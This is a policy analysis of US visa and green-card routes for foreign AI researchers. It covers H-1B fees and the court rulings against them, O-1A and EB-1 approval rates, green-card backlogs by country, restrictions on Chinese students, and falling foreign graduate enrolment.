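Employers outside the H-1B cap include universities, non-profit research bodies, government laboratories and non-profits affiliated with universities. They use the same visa, and their jobs must meet the same definition, but they face no lottery or ranking by pay and can file at any time of year. In practice a hiring committee makes the selection, and its assessment is a far better guide to the quality of a candidate's research than a pay band is.

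This route matters a lot in AI because nearly half of the Chinese-origin researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang found still at American institutions were professors. The $100,000 fee has made the route much harder for people still abroad, and Bloomberg Law reports that the fee stopped nearly all recruiting from abroad by universities and hospitals.

The exemption also ends when the researcher leaves for a company, and anyone the government has never counted against the cap must then enter the draw. If a postdoctoral researcher accepted an offer from an AI company in May 2026, the next registration period would be in March 2027 and the visa would start in October 2027. The company would have to wait 17 months, and could hire the researcher on that visa only if the researcher won the draw. A company that can't wait will usually try for an O-1A.

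### The O-1A

The O-1A has no cap, so there is no lottery. An employer or agent files the petition. Candidates who have not won a major international prize need at least three of eight kinds of evidence: lesser prizes, membership of selective associations, press coverage, judging other people's work, important original contributions, scholarly articles, a critical role at a distinguished organisation, and high pay. An officer then decides whether the evidence as a whole shows that the person is among the small percentage at the top of the field.

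A successful AI researcher can often meet several of these conditions through ordinary work. Papers at NeurIPS count as scholarly articles, reviewing other people's submissions counts as judging, and a widely used method may count as an important contribution. Students with one good paper have much less evidence to offer, as do people who have spent years on unpublished work inside a company, though the company researchers' pay and letters from colleagues may help. The visa lasts up to three years at first, and holders can renew it repeatedly.

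*USCIS Releases Third Quarter Approval Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (Espinoza Jaen, 2026) gives approval rates from official data for the O-1 and for two green-card categories that researchers often use.

| Quarter | O-1 | EB-1A | National interest waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 94.4% | 74.7% | 62.7% |
| January–March 2025 | 94.6% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| April–June 2025 | 93.8% | 66.5% | 54.0% |
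| July–September 2025 | 92.7% | 53.4% | 35.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 91.0% | 47.5% | 42.5% |
| January–March 2026 | 91.2% | 41.8% | 48.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 91.0% | 32.2% | 55.3% |

The O-1 has changed little. In January to March 2026, USCIS approved 6,915 petitions and refused 668, according to VisaNation Law Group's *USCIS Approval Rates Q2 2026 Insights For EB-2 NIW, O-1, & EB-1A*. The figures combine scientists with artists and performers, who must meet a separate test, so the approval rate for the O-1A alone may differ.

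### EB-1 and the national interest waiver

Leading researchers usually apply for a green card in the top employment category, EB-1, or the one below it, EB-2. EB-1 has two options for them. EB-1A, for people of extraordinary ability, requires a major prize or three of ten kinds of evidence, most of them similar to those for the O-1A. Applicants don't need an employer. The other option, for outstanding professors and researchers, requires a job offer, international recognition and at least three years' experience.

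EB-2 is for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability. Normally an employer must sponsor them and show that no suitable American worker is available. The national interest waiver removes both requirements. To get it, applicants must show that their work has substantial merit and national importance, that they are well placed to carry it out, and that the country would benefit from waiving them.

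The fall in EB-1A approvals is striking because the O-1A has a very similar test. Part of the gap in approval rates exists because companies and their lawyers choose whom to put forward for an O-1A, while anyone can apply for an EB-1A. But that difference alone doesn't explain the fall, since it already existed in late 2024, when USCIS approved about three-quarters of EB-1A petitions.

VisaNation Law Group's *FY 2026 Approval Rates Show Increased Scrutiny* links the stricter treatment to a large increase in applications. Petitions for the national interest waiver tripled from 21,973 in 2022 to 66,276 in 2025, and many of the new ones may have been weak. This explanation is plausible for the waiver, since Mondaq reports that its approval rate fell every year over the same period, from about 96 to 55 percent. Mondaq also reports that the small number of petitions in 2022 had inflated the 96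 percent figure.

Weaker applications explain the recent fall in EB-1A approvals less well. If they were the only cause, refusals should have risen while approvals held steady. Instead, approvals fell by 21 percent, from 2,180 in October to December 2025 to 1,723 in January to March 2026, according to VisaNation Law Group. Refusals barely changed, from 2,414 to 2,405. This pattern looks more like stricter judging, although officers may have decided a different mix of cases in the two quarters.

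Researchers whose employer will petition for them have a safer option in the outstanding professors and researchers category. USCIS approved 94.8 percent of these petitions in October to December 2025, twice the EB-1A rate. The stricter judging of EB-1A petitions therefore mainly affects people who apply alone, such as founders, and those too early in their careers to have the three years' experience that the employer-sponsored category requires.

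QF News' *USCIS Reports Declining Approval Rates for EB-2 NIW and EB-1A*, a second-hand report, put processing times in September 2025 at 16.5 months for EB-1A and 17.5 months for the national interest waiver. Applicants can pay for a faster decision. A proposal to change the deadlines for this service was under White House review in October 2026, according to Prokerala's *Indian EB-2 green card queue stays frozen in 2013*.

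### The green-card queue

Some approved applicants must wait for a green card because the number is limited by category and by country of birth. The law provides at least 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, according to Business Today's *US December 2025 visa bulletin* (2025), and EB-2 gets 28.6 percent of them, or about 40,000. The State Department's *India Per-Country Limit Reached in the EB-2 Category* (2026) explains that people born in any one country can receive no more than 7 percent of the total, spread across the categories. That is about 2,800 EB-2 green cards a year for India, the same as for a small country such as Iceland. Spouses and children count toward these limits. A country can get more if others leave places unused.

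EB-2 as a whole is also short of places. If USCIS approved 55 percent of the national interest waiver petitions filed in 2025, those applicants alone would need about 36,600 of the 40,000 places, before counting their families or anyone sponsored by an employer. This helps explain why even people from countries with no special backlog now have to wait.

Each applicant has a *priority date*, usually the day the first paperwork was filed. Every month the State Department publishes cutoff dates, and only people with earlier priority dates can get green cards. The table compares the cutoffs for December 2025 (UT Southwestern, *December 2025 Visa Bulletin*, 2025) and November 2026 (NoticeWatch, *Visa Bulletin priority dates*, 2026). The last column estimates the wait for someone who joined the queue in November 2026, if the cutoff keeps moving at the same pace.

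| Category and country of birth | Cutoff in December 2025 | Cutoff in November 2026 | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1, India | 15 March 2022 | 1 February 2023 | 4 years |
| EB-1, China | 22 January 2023 | 1 August 2023 | 6 years |
| EB-2, India | 15 May 2013 | 1 November 2013 | 26 years |
| EB-2, China | 1 June 2021 | 1 October 2021 | 14 years |

For EB-2 applicants born in India, the cutoff date advanced by five and a half months in eleven months. It was still 13 years short of November 2026, a gap that would take 26 years to cover at that rate. Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026) reports that the date didn't move in December, and including that month raises the estimate to more than 28 years. For most other countries, EB-1 had no queue in November and the EB-2 cutoff was 1 April 2025.

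China is nearly eight years ahead of India at the front of the EB-2 queue (Business Today, *US Visa Bulletin*, 2026), but the Chinese date moved even more slowly than the Indian one over these eleven months. A Chinese-born researcher who joins the queue today could wait far longer than the five years that people now at the front have waited.

These estimates are rough because the cutoff dates move unevenly. The government advanced many of them in spring 2026 because entry bans on some nationalities had left green cards unused, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of State Releases April 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026). By May the Indian EB-2 date had advanced 14 months since December, to July 2014. Then India used up its places for the year, and the date moved back ten months in June. Anyone estimating the wait in May would have thought the queue was clearing quickly.

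A researcher can sometimes avoid the long EB-2 queue by qualifying for EB-1, because an approved applicant normally keeps the earlier priority date. Suppose someone born in India applied for a national interest waiver in January 2022 and was approved. People who applied in late 2013 are still ahead of them in the EB-2 queue. If the researcher qualifies for EB-1 in 2026, their January 2022 priority date is already before the EB-1 cutoff, so a green card is available immediately. A refused EB-1A petition can therefore add decades to an Indian-born researcher's wait, but might add only a year or two for someone born in France.

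Most people can keep working while they wait for a green card. Khabar's *What Does the Jump in Visa Bulletin Mean* explains that H-1B holders with an approved green-card petition can extend their visas three years at a time without limit, and that their spouses can work. But a new employer has to file a new H-1B petition, and founding a company is harder than with a green card. Country of birth alone determines which queue a person joins, so someone born in India stays in the Indian queue even with a bachelor's degree from Stanford.

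## The $100,000 H-1B fee and whom it affects

For most of the ten months to July 2026, an American employer that wanted to bring a new H-1B worker from abroad had to pay the government $100,000. Few employers paid, and courts have since blocked the fee. But the Trump administration is appealing, and it has proposed a replacement that would apply to foreign graduates of American universities, who are far more important to AI than workers hired from abroad.

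### What the proclamation required

President Trump created the fee by proclamation on 19 September 2025, to take effect two days later and last for 12 months. The proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (White House, 2025), barred people from entering the country on a new H-1B unless their employer had paid the fee. Employers had previously paid about $2,000 to $5,000 in fees, according to the Reuters report *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (Raymond, 2026).

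Trump imposed the fee under the president's power over entry to the United States, so whether an employer owed it depended mainly on where the worker was. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee* summarises the guidance that USCIS issued in October 2025. Employers owed the fee for people who were abroad without a valid H-1B visa, but not for students who changed to an H-1B inside the United States or H-1B workers who extended their stay.

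Suppose a company offered the same job to two equally qualified new AI PhDs, one a Stanford graduate working on OPT and the other a Zurich graduate still living in Zurich. The company would have to pay the $100,000 fee only if it hired the Zurich graduate.

The proclamation let the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt a person, a company or a whole industry if doing so was in the national interest, so the government could have exempted every AI researcher. In its guidance, USCIS instead described exceptions as "extraordinarily rare" and required, among other things, that no American worker be available for the job. A university would struggle to show this for a postdoctoral post with dozens of applicants, even if the foreign candidate was by far the best.

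### The court rulings

The lawsuits depend on whether the payment is a restriction on entry or a tax. Immigration law lets the president suspend the entry of any group of foreigners when he finds that their entry would harm the country. *Court Rejects Chamber of Commerce’s Bid to Bar $100K H-1B Entry Bar*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that favours less immigration, argues that the Supreme Court has read this power very broadly.

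Judge Beryl Howell in Washington, D.C., took a similar view in December 2025, when she ruled against the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities. She reasoned that the payment served a different purpose from the fees Congress had set and so didn't unlawfully override them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Homeland Security*. The challengers argued on appeal that her reasoning would let a president rewrite domestic law by attaching conditions to entry.

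The legal case against the fee grew stronger in February 2026, when the Supreme Court overturned Trump's global tariffs. The justices found that a president needs explicit authority from Congress to raise revenue, and the Chamber's lawyers told the appeals court that the fee also lacked this authority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tariff Ruling Undermines $100,000 Trump H-1B Fee, Chamber Says* (2026).

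On 8 June, Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states that had also sued. He found that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorised, and that the agencies had skipped the public consultation the law requires. He struck down the whole policy but put the fee back in force by briefly pausing his order, as Barnes & Thornburg's *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision* explains. The pause ended on 24 July, when the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, refused to suspend his ruling during the government's appeal.

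Trump nevertheless extended the fee on 18 September by a year, to 21 September 2027. According to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026), he also signed an executive order calling for closer scrutiny of employers that hire foreign workers, especially those accused of laying off Americans while using the H-1B. The order could matter more to large AI companies than the fee does, because several big technology companies have cut staff while sponsoring foreign workers, and paying the fee doesn't protect them from investigation.

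Around the start of October, a federal judge in California also struck down the agencies' policies for carrying out the proclamation, again because the agencies had not followed the required procedure (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*).

While these rulings stand, the government can't collect the fee. The Washington appeal was still undecided in late July, according to the National Law Review, more than four months after the date set for oral argument. Even if the government wins that appeal, the fee probably won't return, because the Massachusetts ruling set the policy aside for everyone. The government would also have to overturn the Massachusetts and California rulings, or win in the Supreme Court.

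### What the fee costs different employers

An H-1B petition usually covers three years, so the fee comes to about $33,000 a year. The table compares the fee with four illustrative salaries. The last column shows what happens if the worker leaves after a year.

| Person hired from abroad | Yearly pay | Fee as a share of three years' pay | Fee as a share of one year's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher at a frontier lab | $1,000,000 | 3% | 10% |
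| New PhD at an ordinary company | $160,000 | 21% | 63% |
| Researcher at a start-up, paid partly in shares | $120,000 | 28% | 83% |
| Postdoctoral researcher | $65,000 | 51% | 154% |

Frontier labs could easily afford the fee, and they would seldom owe it. Most of their foreign recruits seem to have American doctorates and can change to H-1B status without leaving the country, which exempts them from the fee. An established researcher abroad may qualify for an O-1A visa, which doesn't carry the fee.

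Start-ups are more exposed to the fee because they have to pay it in cash before filing the petition. A company with $2 million in the bank would spend 5 percent of it on the fee for one hire. The Chamber of Commerce has called the fee unfair to start-ups and smaller businesses for similar reasons, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026).

The employer also risks losing the worker. Once a researcher is in the country on an H-1B, a rival company can normally hire them without paying the fee. A small company could therefore spend $100,000 to bring someone from Zurich and lose them to another lab a year later.

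The fee threatened to hurt universities most, because they hire many low-paid researchers and often recruit abroad. It also affected them first, because they file petitions all year, whereas many companies had no new petitions to file until after the March 2026 lottery. Judge Howell cited this difference when she refused to delay the Chamber's case. Court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse list statements from nine universities, including Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois, both leading centres of AI research.

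Washington University in St. Louis told the court that its anaesthesiology department had been about to file one petition in the week the fee began, with two more to follow. This anecdote concerns doctors and comes from a party with an interest in the case, but it fits Bloomberg Law's report that such recruiting had almost stopped.

Universities can instead bring in postdocs on the J-1 exchange visa, which the fee doesn't cover. It is a worse option for those who hope to stay, because some J-1 holders must go home for two years before they can get an H-1B or a green card. Separately, in January 2026 the governor of Texas barred the state's public universities from sponsoring any H-1B worker without written permission from a state agency, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

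Raymond reports that few employers had paid the fee by July 2026, so for most employers it worked more like a ban than a price. But the number of payments doesn't measure how many researchers the fee kept out, because some employers probably used other visas and others had good reason to wait for the courts. The fee probably kept out few top AI researchers, since most of them reach American industry through American graduate schools.

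### A replacement that would reach graduates

The proposed replacement would cover those graduates. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed charging $103,265 for every H-1B petition that counts against the yearly cap. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) includes petitions for people with American advanced degrees, and the charge wouldn't depend on where the worker lives.

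| Hire | 2025 fee | Proposed fee |
|---|---|---|
| New PhD on OPT joins a company | None | $103,265 |
| Researcher abroad joins a company | $100,000 | $103,265 |
| Researcher abroad joins a university | $100,000 | None |
| University's H-1B researcher joins a company and enters the cap for the first time | None | $103,265 |
| Company renews a worker's H-1B | None | None |

Unlike the 2025 fee, which fell heavily on universities and spared most of their graduates, the proposed fee would spare universities and fall on their graduates. Mullick (2026) notes in *U.S. proposes $103,265 fee for new H-1B cap-subject petitions* that it could raise the cost of hiring foreign graduates on student visas. For a company that pays a new PhD $160,000 a year, the fee would add about 22 percent to three years of salary. DHS would charge it on top of all other fees and payments, so a company hiring from abroad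 could owe $203,265 if the courts revived the 2025 fee.

Frontier labs might even gain, because if the fee drove other employers out of the lottery, the labs' own candidates would have better odds. A lab willing to pay a researcher $1 million a year would probably pay $103,265 to avoid a one-in-four chance of losing them. Start-ups and ordinary companies would probably lose out, so the fee could push more of the remaining foreign researchers towards the richest employers.

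The legal argument would be different too. DHS presents the charge as a way to recover the cost of running the immigration system, under a law that lets it set fees to cover the cost of immigration services. If employers filled all 85,000 places, the charge would raise about $8.8 billion a year. The proposal counts costs at several agencies, including the immigration courts and the enforcement service, much of whose work is unrelated to H-1B petitions. Accounting Today's *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority* (2026) treats the limits of that law as the main question. Opponents will surely point out that the cost calculation produced a figure close to the one Trump had already chosen.

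The plan was still a proposal when the public comment period ended in late September 2026. DHS must publish a final rule before it can charge anyone.

### Uncertainty as a separate cost

The fee also caused trouble for people it did not apply to. *Presidential Proclamation*, a note by the law firm Foster Global, reports that when Trump announced the fee on a Friday, he described it as an annual charge on all H-1Bs, including renewals. The proclamation's text contained no annual charge. It took effect early that Sunday, so H-1B workers who were abroad had to decide whether to fly back at once, and some employers warned their staff not to travel. USCIS said that Saturday that existing visas were unaffected.

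Students waited longer to learn whether the fee applied to them. The White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025) described the payment as due with "any new H-1B visa petitions", which seemed to include theirs. USCIS did not make clear until 20 October, a month after the announcement, that people who changed status inside the country were exempt.

Even then, a student could lose the exemption. Someone who leaves the country before USCIS approves a change of status normally gives up that request and has to enter on a new visa. While the fee was in force, an AI researcher who flew to a conference abroad before approval could have cost their employer $100,000. Skipping the conference avoided that risk, but young researchers who did so missed a chance to meet future colleagues and employers.

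The fee also made losing a job riskier for H-1B workers, who normally have up to 60 days to find a new employer, change status or leave. While the fee applied, a company could hire a laid-off researcher within those 60 days without paying it, but would owe $100,000 if the researcher had gone home first and no longer had a valid visa. Workers who know this may avoid less secure jobs, including those at start-ups.

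Employers now have to plan for the March 2027 draw without knowing whether the proposed charge will apply. Suppose a start-up thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it will. The expected cost is about $31,000, but the start-up will pay either nothing or $103,265. If it can't afford the larger amount, it may not enter the draw, and a researcher would then lose a job because of the proposal even if DHS never adopts it.

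Other rules are changing at the same time. The Office of Management and Budget's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* shows that the proposed OPT fees reached the White House for review in August 2026. The plan to change premium processing deadlines has since cleared the same review, according to Hindustan Times' *US premium processing rule for foreign workers clears White House review* (2026). The deadline change may be minor, but an employer's lawyer still has to keep track of it, and small employers have less money for lawyers.

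### How well the case for the fee fits AI researchers

The administration mainly argues that companies use the H-1B to replace Americans with cheaper workers. According to the proclamation, information technology workers made up 32 percent of the H-1B programme in 2003 and more than 65 percent in recent years, and some of the heaviest users are outsourcing companies. The proclamation also cites a study that found employers paid entry-level H-1B technology workers 36 percent less than regular workers.

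If that figure is right, the fee is about the right size to end the practice. On a job that normally pays $90,000, the employer would save about $32,000 a year by hiring an H-1B worker, but the fee would cost about $33,000 a year over three years, leaving no financial reason to prefer the foreign worker. If the worker stayed for six years, the fee would cancel only about half of the saving, because the fee doesn't apply to renewals. The 2025 version also left a large gap, since companies could still hire foreign graduates already in the country without paying the fee.

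The proclamation's argument that employers use H-1B workers to save on wages hardly applies to frontier labs. They pay their researchers far more than most American engineers earn, so they have no wage savings for the fee to offset. The proclamation also cites 6.1 percent unemployment among recent computer science graduates, but new graduates who can't find programming jobs are rarely candidates for jobs designing new training methods.

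The argument that foreign workers hold down American wages is stronger for postdocs. Their pay is low for people with doctorates, and a large supply of foreign scientists may be one reason. The proclamation cites a 2017 study which estimated that wages for American computer scientists in 2001 would have been 2.6 to 5.1 percent higher without foreign workers in the field. If something similar is true of postdocs, a fee could help some Americans. But even a 5 percent raise on a $65,000 salary is only about $3,300 a year, a tenth of the fee's annual cost to the university for each foreign postdoc.

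The proclamation's stated aim was to make abuse more expensive while still letting companies hire "the best of the best". A high fee does this reasonably well when an employer captures most of the value of a worker's output, because the employer will pay the fee for someone exceptional. A university captures much less of that value. If a postdoc invents a better way to train neural networks and publishes it, companies everywhere can use it, and the university may gain little beyond prestige. The university could therefore refuse to pay $100,000 for a researcher who is worth many times that to the country.

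The proposed rule would remove this problem for universities, but a weaker version would remain at start-ups. Many start-ups fail, and their researchers take what they learned to other companies. A start-up choosing between two good candidates would have to count the full $103,265 against the foreign one, although other employers might later get much of the benefit.

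## Graduate school as the main way in

Most top AI researchers from abroad enter the United States as graduate students, years before a company files a visa petition for them. Using data to about 2018, CSET found that two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related subjects at American universities came from abroad. The number of American students on these programmes had not risen since 1990, so foreign students accounted for all the growth.

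About 44,000 foreign students a year earned AI-related master's degrees, and about 3,000 earned doctorates. Figures for all foreign graduate students therefore mostly cover people on short master's courses, who will probably apply AI methods more often than invent them.

An American degree also seems to help people stay. CSET found that about 70 percent of the immigrants whom AI companies sponsored for permanent residence had studied at an American university. Among all foreign AI workers entering the job market each year, somewhat more than half had done so.

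Around 60 percent of foreign AI PhDs joined companies. Among those who did, less than 20 percent worked at small ones, compared with more than 40 percent of their American counterparts. CSET attributes the gap mainly to visa rules, which make sponsorship slow and expensive for a start-up, though some foreign graduates may prefer a secure salary.

### How many foreign graduates stay

CSET collected the career histories of about 2,000 people who had recently earned AI doctorates in the United States. About 90 percent of the foreign graduates took a job in the country after graduating, and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years. O'Brien cites a lower official figure, about three-quarters, for science and engineering as a whole, but that figure covers people who graduated later.

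Stay rates were above 90 percent for graduates from China, India, Iran and Taiwan, and around 75 percent for Europeans. Indian and Chinese graduates face the longest green-card queues, yet they were among the most likely to stay. At the time, most of them evidently still preferred a long wait in America to the jobs available at home.

CSET had no AI-specific data beyond five years, but based on earlier studies, it expected later stay rates to be high too. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers, 87 were still at American institutions after six years, which fits that expectation.

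A stay rate depends on how researchers treat people they can't find. Suppose a study looks for 100 foreign graduates five years after their doctorates, finds 75 in the United States and 10 abroad, and can't trace the other 15. The stay rate is 88 percent (75 of 85) if the study ignores the missing 15, but 75 percent if it assumes they all left. People who go home may be harder to trace from English-language sources, so studies based on public career histories could overstate the rate.

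Stay rates also reflect admissions from years earlier. A five-year rate measured in 2026 covers people who graduated in 2021 and started their doctorates around 2016, so it can't show a fall in the number of students arriving now.

The stay rate doesn't reflect a fall in the number of students who start. With CSET's 3,000 foreign doctorates a year and a stay rate of 80 percent, 2,400 people from each year's group are still in the country after five years. If 15 percent fewer students start, that number falls to 2,040, but the stay rate is still 80 percent. Departures alone would cause the same loss only if the stay rate fell to 68 percent, which would alarm people who follow these figures.

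A hint of this problem had already appeared in CSET's data. Stay rates had not fallen, but three times as many universities reported in 2018 as in 2016 that foreign applicants had turned them down to study in their home country or a third country. This is a count of universities, so it doesn't show how many students they lost.

### Proclamation 10043

Since June 2020 the United States has barred some Chinese graduate students from entering because of where they previously studied or worked. President Trump ordered the ban in Proclamation 10043, *Suspension of Entry as Nonimmigrants of Certain Students and Researchers* (White House, 2020). The Biden administration kept enforcing it, according to Law and Border, an immigration law firm.

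The ban applies to Chinese citizens who want an F or J visa for graduate study or research. It covers those who have ever studied, worked or done research at an organisation that "implements or supports" China's strategy of military-civil fusion, and those who currently receive funding from one. The American Institute of Physics describes this strategy as making the country's resources easy to switch between military and civilian uses. The ban exempts undergraduates and people in fields that the government considers irrelevant to the strategy, but AI is unlikely to be one of those fields.

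A Chinese student's choice of university at 18 can therefore rule out an American doctorate at 22, whatever the student has worked on since.

Trump argued in the proclamation that China was running a large campaign to acquire American technology, partly to modernise its army, and used some graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to collect intellectual property. A White House fact sheet released the same day presented the ban as a defence against theft. The argument has some force in AI, because the same methods can often serve civilian and military purposes, and doctoral students learn much that never appears in a paper.

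However, the ban is poorly aimed at the most valuable secrets, which are in frontier labs rather than universities. The proclamation covers only F and J visas, so it does not stop a company from bringing in the same person on an H-1B or O-1A.

The policy may also keep out many people who would have stayed. If barred students behaved like the Chinese graduates in CSET's data, at least 90 of every 100 would still have been in the United States five years after graduating. The true number is probably lower, since students with military funding may face more pressure to go home. But even if only half had stayed, barring them would be a large loss to American research, which the policy is meant to protect.

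By autumn 2020 the State Department had revoked about 1,000 existing visas under the proclamation, according to Law and Border. That count is a poor measure of the ban's full effect, because it excludes applicants whom consulates later refused and students who never applied.

Law and Border calls the ban vague and too broad, and argues that narrower measures would do more to stop illicit technology transfers. Applicants can't easily tell whether a university "supports" military-civil fusion, because many universities do some defence work. In November 2026, Damien Ma of Carnegie China, which produced the latest NeurIPS count, argued in The Washington Post that the government should rescind the proclamation.

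### How tension with China affected students

Even students whom the ban doesn't cover may decide against an American doctorate if they expect a hostile reception. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues used career histories and publication records to estimate how rising tension between the two countries affected where scientists trained and worked, in *Building a Wall Around Science*, a working paper first issued in 2024. They found that ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to start an American doctorate and 4 percent less likely to stay in the United States after finishing one.

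Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares how two groups changed over the same period. Suppose the share of Chinese students choosing an American doctorate fell from 40 to 33 percent, while the share in a comparison group fell from 30 to 29 percent. Without the tension, the Chinese share would presumably also have fallen by one point, to 39 percent. The actual share, 33 percent, is about 15 percent lower than that.

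The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. If Chinese universities were improving faster than those in other countries, some students would have stayed in China anyway, and the estimate could overstate the effect of politics.

Together, the two effects mean that of every 100 Chinese graduates who would otherwise have trained and stayed in America, about 82 did so (0.85 × 0.96 ≈ 0.82). Of the other 18, 15 never started an American doctorate, so most of the loss would not show up in a stay rate.

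Flynn and colleagues also found that ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8 to 11 percent less productive, with no similar decline among researchers in China. They conclude that formal policy can't explain all of these changes and that perceived hostility must have played a part. For example, in 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a series of investigations into scientists with links to China. According to Time, it led to charges against more than two dozen academics. If fear of such treatment keeps students away, rescinding Proclamation 10043 would bring back only some of them.

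These estimates cover all of science, and AI may differ. Pay in AI is unusually high, which gives students a stronger reason to come, but the field is also unusually sensitive politically.

The outlook for Chinese students worsened in May 2025, when the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" their visas, including those of students in "critical fields", according to FDD's *Escalating Science and Tech Rivalry, State Department Announces Plans to Revoke Chinese* (2025). Two weeks later Trump wrote that Chinese students would keep their access to American universities as part of a trade deal. APS News' *Chinese students to retain visas; National Academies seeks to cut red tape* (2025) describes this as an apparent retreat. Chinese students deciding that summer whether to study in the United States would have had good reason to wonder how long the new promise would last.

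### Enrolment in 2025 and 2026

The number of new foreign students at American universities fell from 277,118 to 228,123 in the 2025/26 academic year, according to *11 charts that explain the latest US international student data* (Nair, 2026). The figures come from Open Doors, the Institute of International Education's yearly count. The institute also surveyed about 800 universities in autumn 2026. The table compares the results of the count and the survey, taken from the institute's announcement (Childs, 2026) and *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (Alonso, 2026).

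| Change from a year earlier | 2025/26, full count | Autumn 2026, early survey |
|---|---|---|
| All foreign students, including those on OPT | −3% | −9% |
| New students | −18% | −15% |
| Graduate students | −13% | −15% |
| Undergraduates | −0.3% | −3% |
| Graduates working on OPT | +14% | −6% |

If the survey is right, about 30 percent fewer new students arrived in 2026 than in 2024 (0.82 × 0.85 = 0.70).

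The decline so far has been mostly among foreign master's students, whose number fell by 22 percent in 2025/26. The number of foreign doctoral students rose by 3 percent that year. This rise offers only limited reassurance for AI research, because the doctoral total includes everyone who started in the past five years or so and can rise while fewer new students arrive.

Suppose every doctorate takes five years, and universities admitted 70 foreign students in 2020 because of the pandemic, 100 a year from 2021 to 2024, and 85 in 2025.

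| Academic year | Years in which the students started | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 2020–2024 | 470 |
| 2025/26 | 2021–2025 | 485 |
| 2026/27, if 85 more start | 2022–2026 | 470 |

In a made-up example, new admissions fall by 15 percent in 2025, but the total still rises by 3 percent because the small pandemic class has finished. The 3 percent rise in the real total is therefore compatible with a steep fall in new doctoral students.

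OPT numbers lag in the same way. Childs attributes the 14 percent rise to strong growth in graduate enrolment in earlier years. Numbers fell 6 percent in autumn 2026, the first fall in five years. Alonso links this partly to a pause of several months in processing OPT applications from citizens of countries under Trump's travel ban. Those countries include Iran, whose AI graduates had been among the most likely to stay.

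The number of Indian graduate students fell by 34 percent in 2025/26, to 116,609, while the number from China fell by 5 percent, to 114,043. The Chinese figure matters more for top AI research because China is the largest foreign source of NeurIPS authors in the United States. But it is a poor guide to the best students, who are a tiny part of the total and may have better offers elsewhere.

In the autumn 2026 survey, 88 percent of universities blamed problems with visa applications for the decline, 70 percent blamed travel restrictions, 60 percent said students were choosing other countries, and 45 percent mentioned cost. These are the opinions of universities, which have an interest in easier visas but also hear directly from the students who don't arrive.

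### Limits on how long students can stay

Of the main restrictions that the government has tried to place on foreign doctoral students, several were not in force in early December 2026.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 | In force since June 2020 |
| Four-year limit on student stays | Issued in July 2026, struck down in November |
| OPT fees of $70,000 and $30,000 | Proposed in October 2026 |
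| Curbs on research funding linked to 58 more Chinese universities | Requested by a member of Congress |

Since 1979, foreign students have been able to stay for as long as their course lasts. The July 2026 rule would have admitted them for at most four years, after which they would have needed the government's permission to stay longer. The American Council on Education, a universities' association, reports in *Federal Court Blocks DHS Rule Ending Duration of Status for International Students* (2026) that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) justified the change as a way to strengthen screening and monitoring. The association replied that DHS already tracks foreign students closely through a national database.

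The limit would have been especially awkward for doctoral students, since most doctorates take at least five years. After four years of research, a student could have had to wait for a decision from an agency with a large backlog. The rule would also have restricted changes of subject and second degrees at the same level, which might have blocked a physicist with a master's degree from earning a second one in machine learning.

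Judge Dennis Saylor suspended the rule in September, before it took effect, and struck it down on 16 November. Gibson (2026), in *Judge Vacates Trump Administration Limit on International Student Visas*, reports that Saylor thought DHS was trying to discourage what Congress had created the student visa to encourage. Trump's first administration had proposed a similar limit in 2020, which Biden withdrew, so students can't rule out another attempt.

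Some threats have targeted particular institutions. According to Gibson, DHS tried in May 2025 to stop Harvard from enrolling any foreign students. A court blocked this, but in October 2026 the administration opened a new investigation into the university's use of the J-1 exchange visa. AsiaOne's *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked the Defense Department to extend existing restrictions on research funding to the 58 universities and to 62 Chinese laboratories. These restrictions would not bar anyone from entering the country, but they might make American professors wary of working with people from those institutions.

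### The proposed OPT fees

DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) would set a fee of $70,000 for a graduate's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later period. An AI PhD who used all three years would cost the university $100,000. If DHS also adopts its proposed H-1B charge, the university and the employer would together pay more than $200,000 to take that graduate from a doctorate to a company job on an H-1B. The comment period on the OPT fees closed on 9 November, according to NoticeWatch's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), and DHS has not issued a final rule.

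DHS argues that the fees would reduce fraud and protect American workers. IFP's *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026) describes an investigation that found more than 10,000 people on OPT working for "highly suspect employers", some of which listed home addresses as the workplace of hundreds of graduates. Even if every case were fraudulent, these cases would be only about 3 percent of people on OPT, and IFP argues that DHS could bar the suspect employers instead. DHS also wants to stop companies from using OPT to avoid the H-1B fee, which is a more coherent reason for such a large sum.

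The fees could affect doctoral students more than DHS suggests. According to IFP, the department played down OPT's importance by noting that only about 20 percent of foreign students used it in 2024. But most of the others had not graduated yet, and 67 percent of those who finish a doctorate use OPT.

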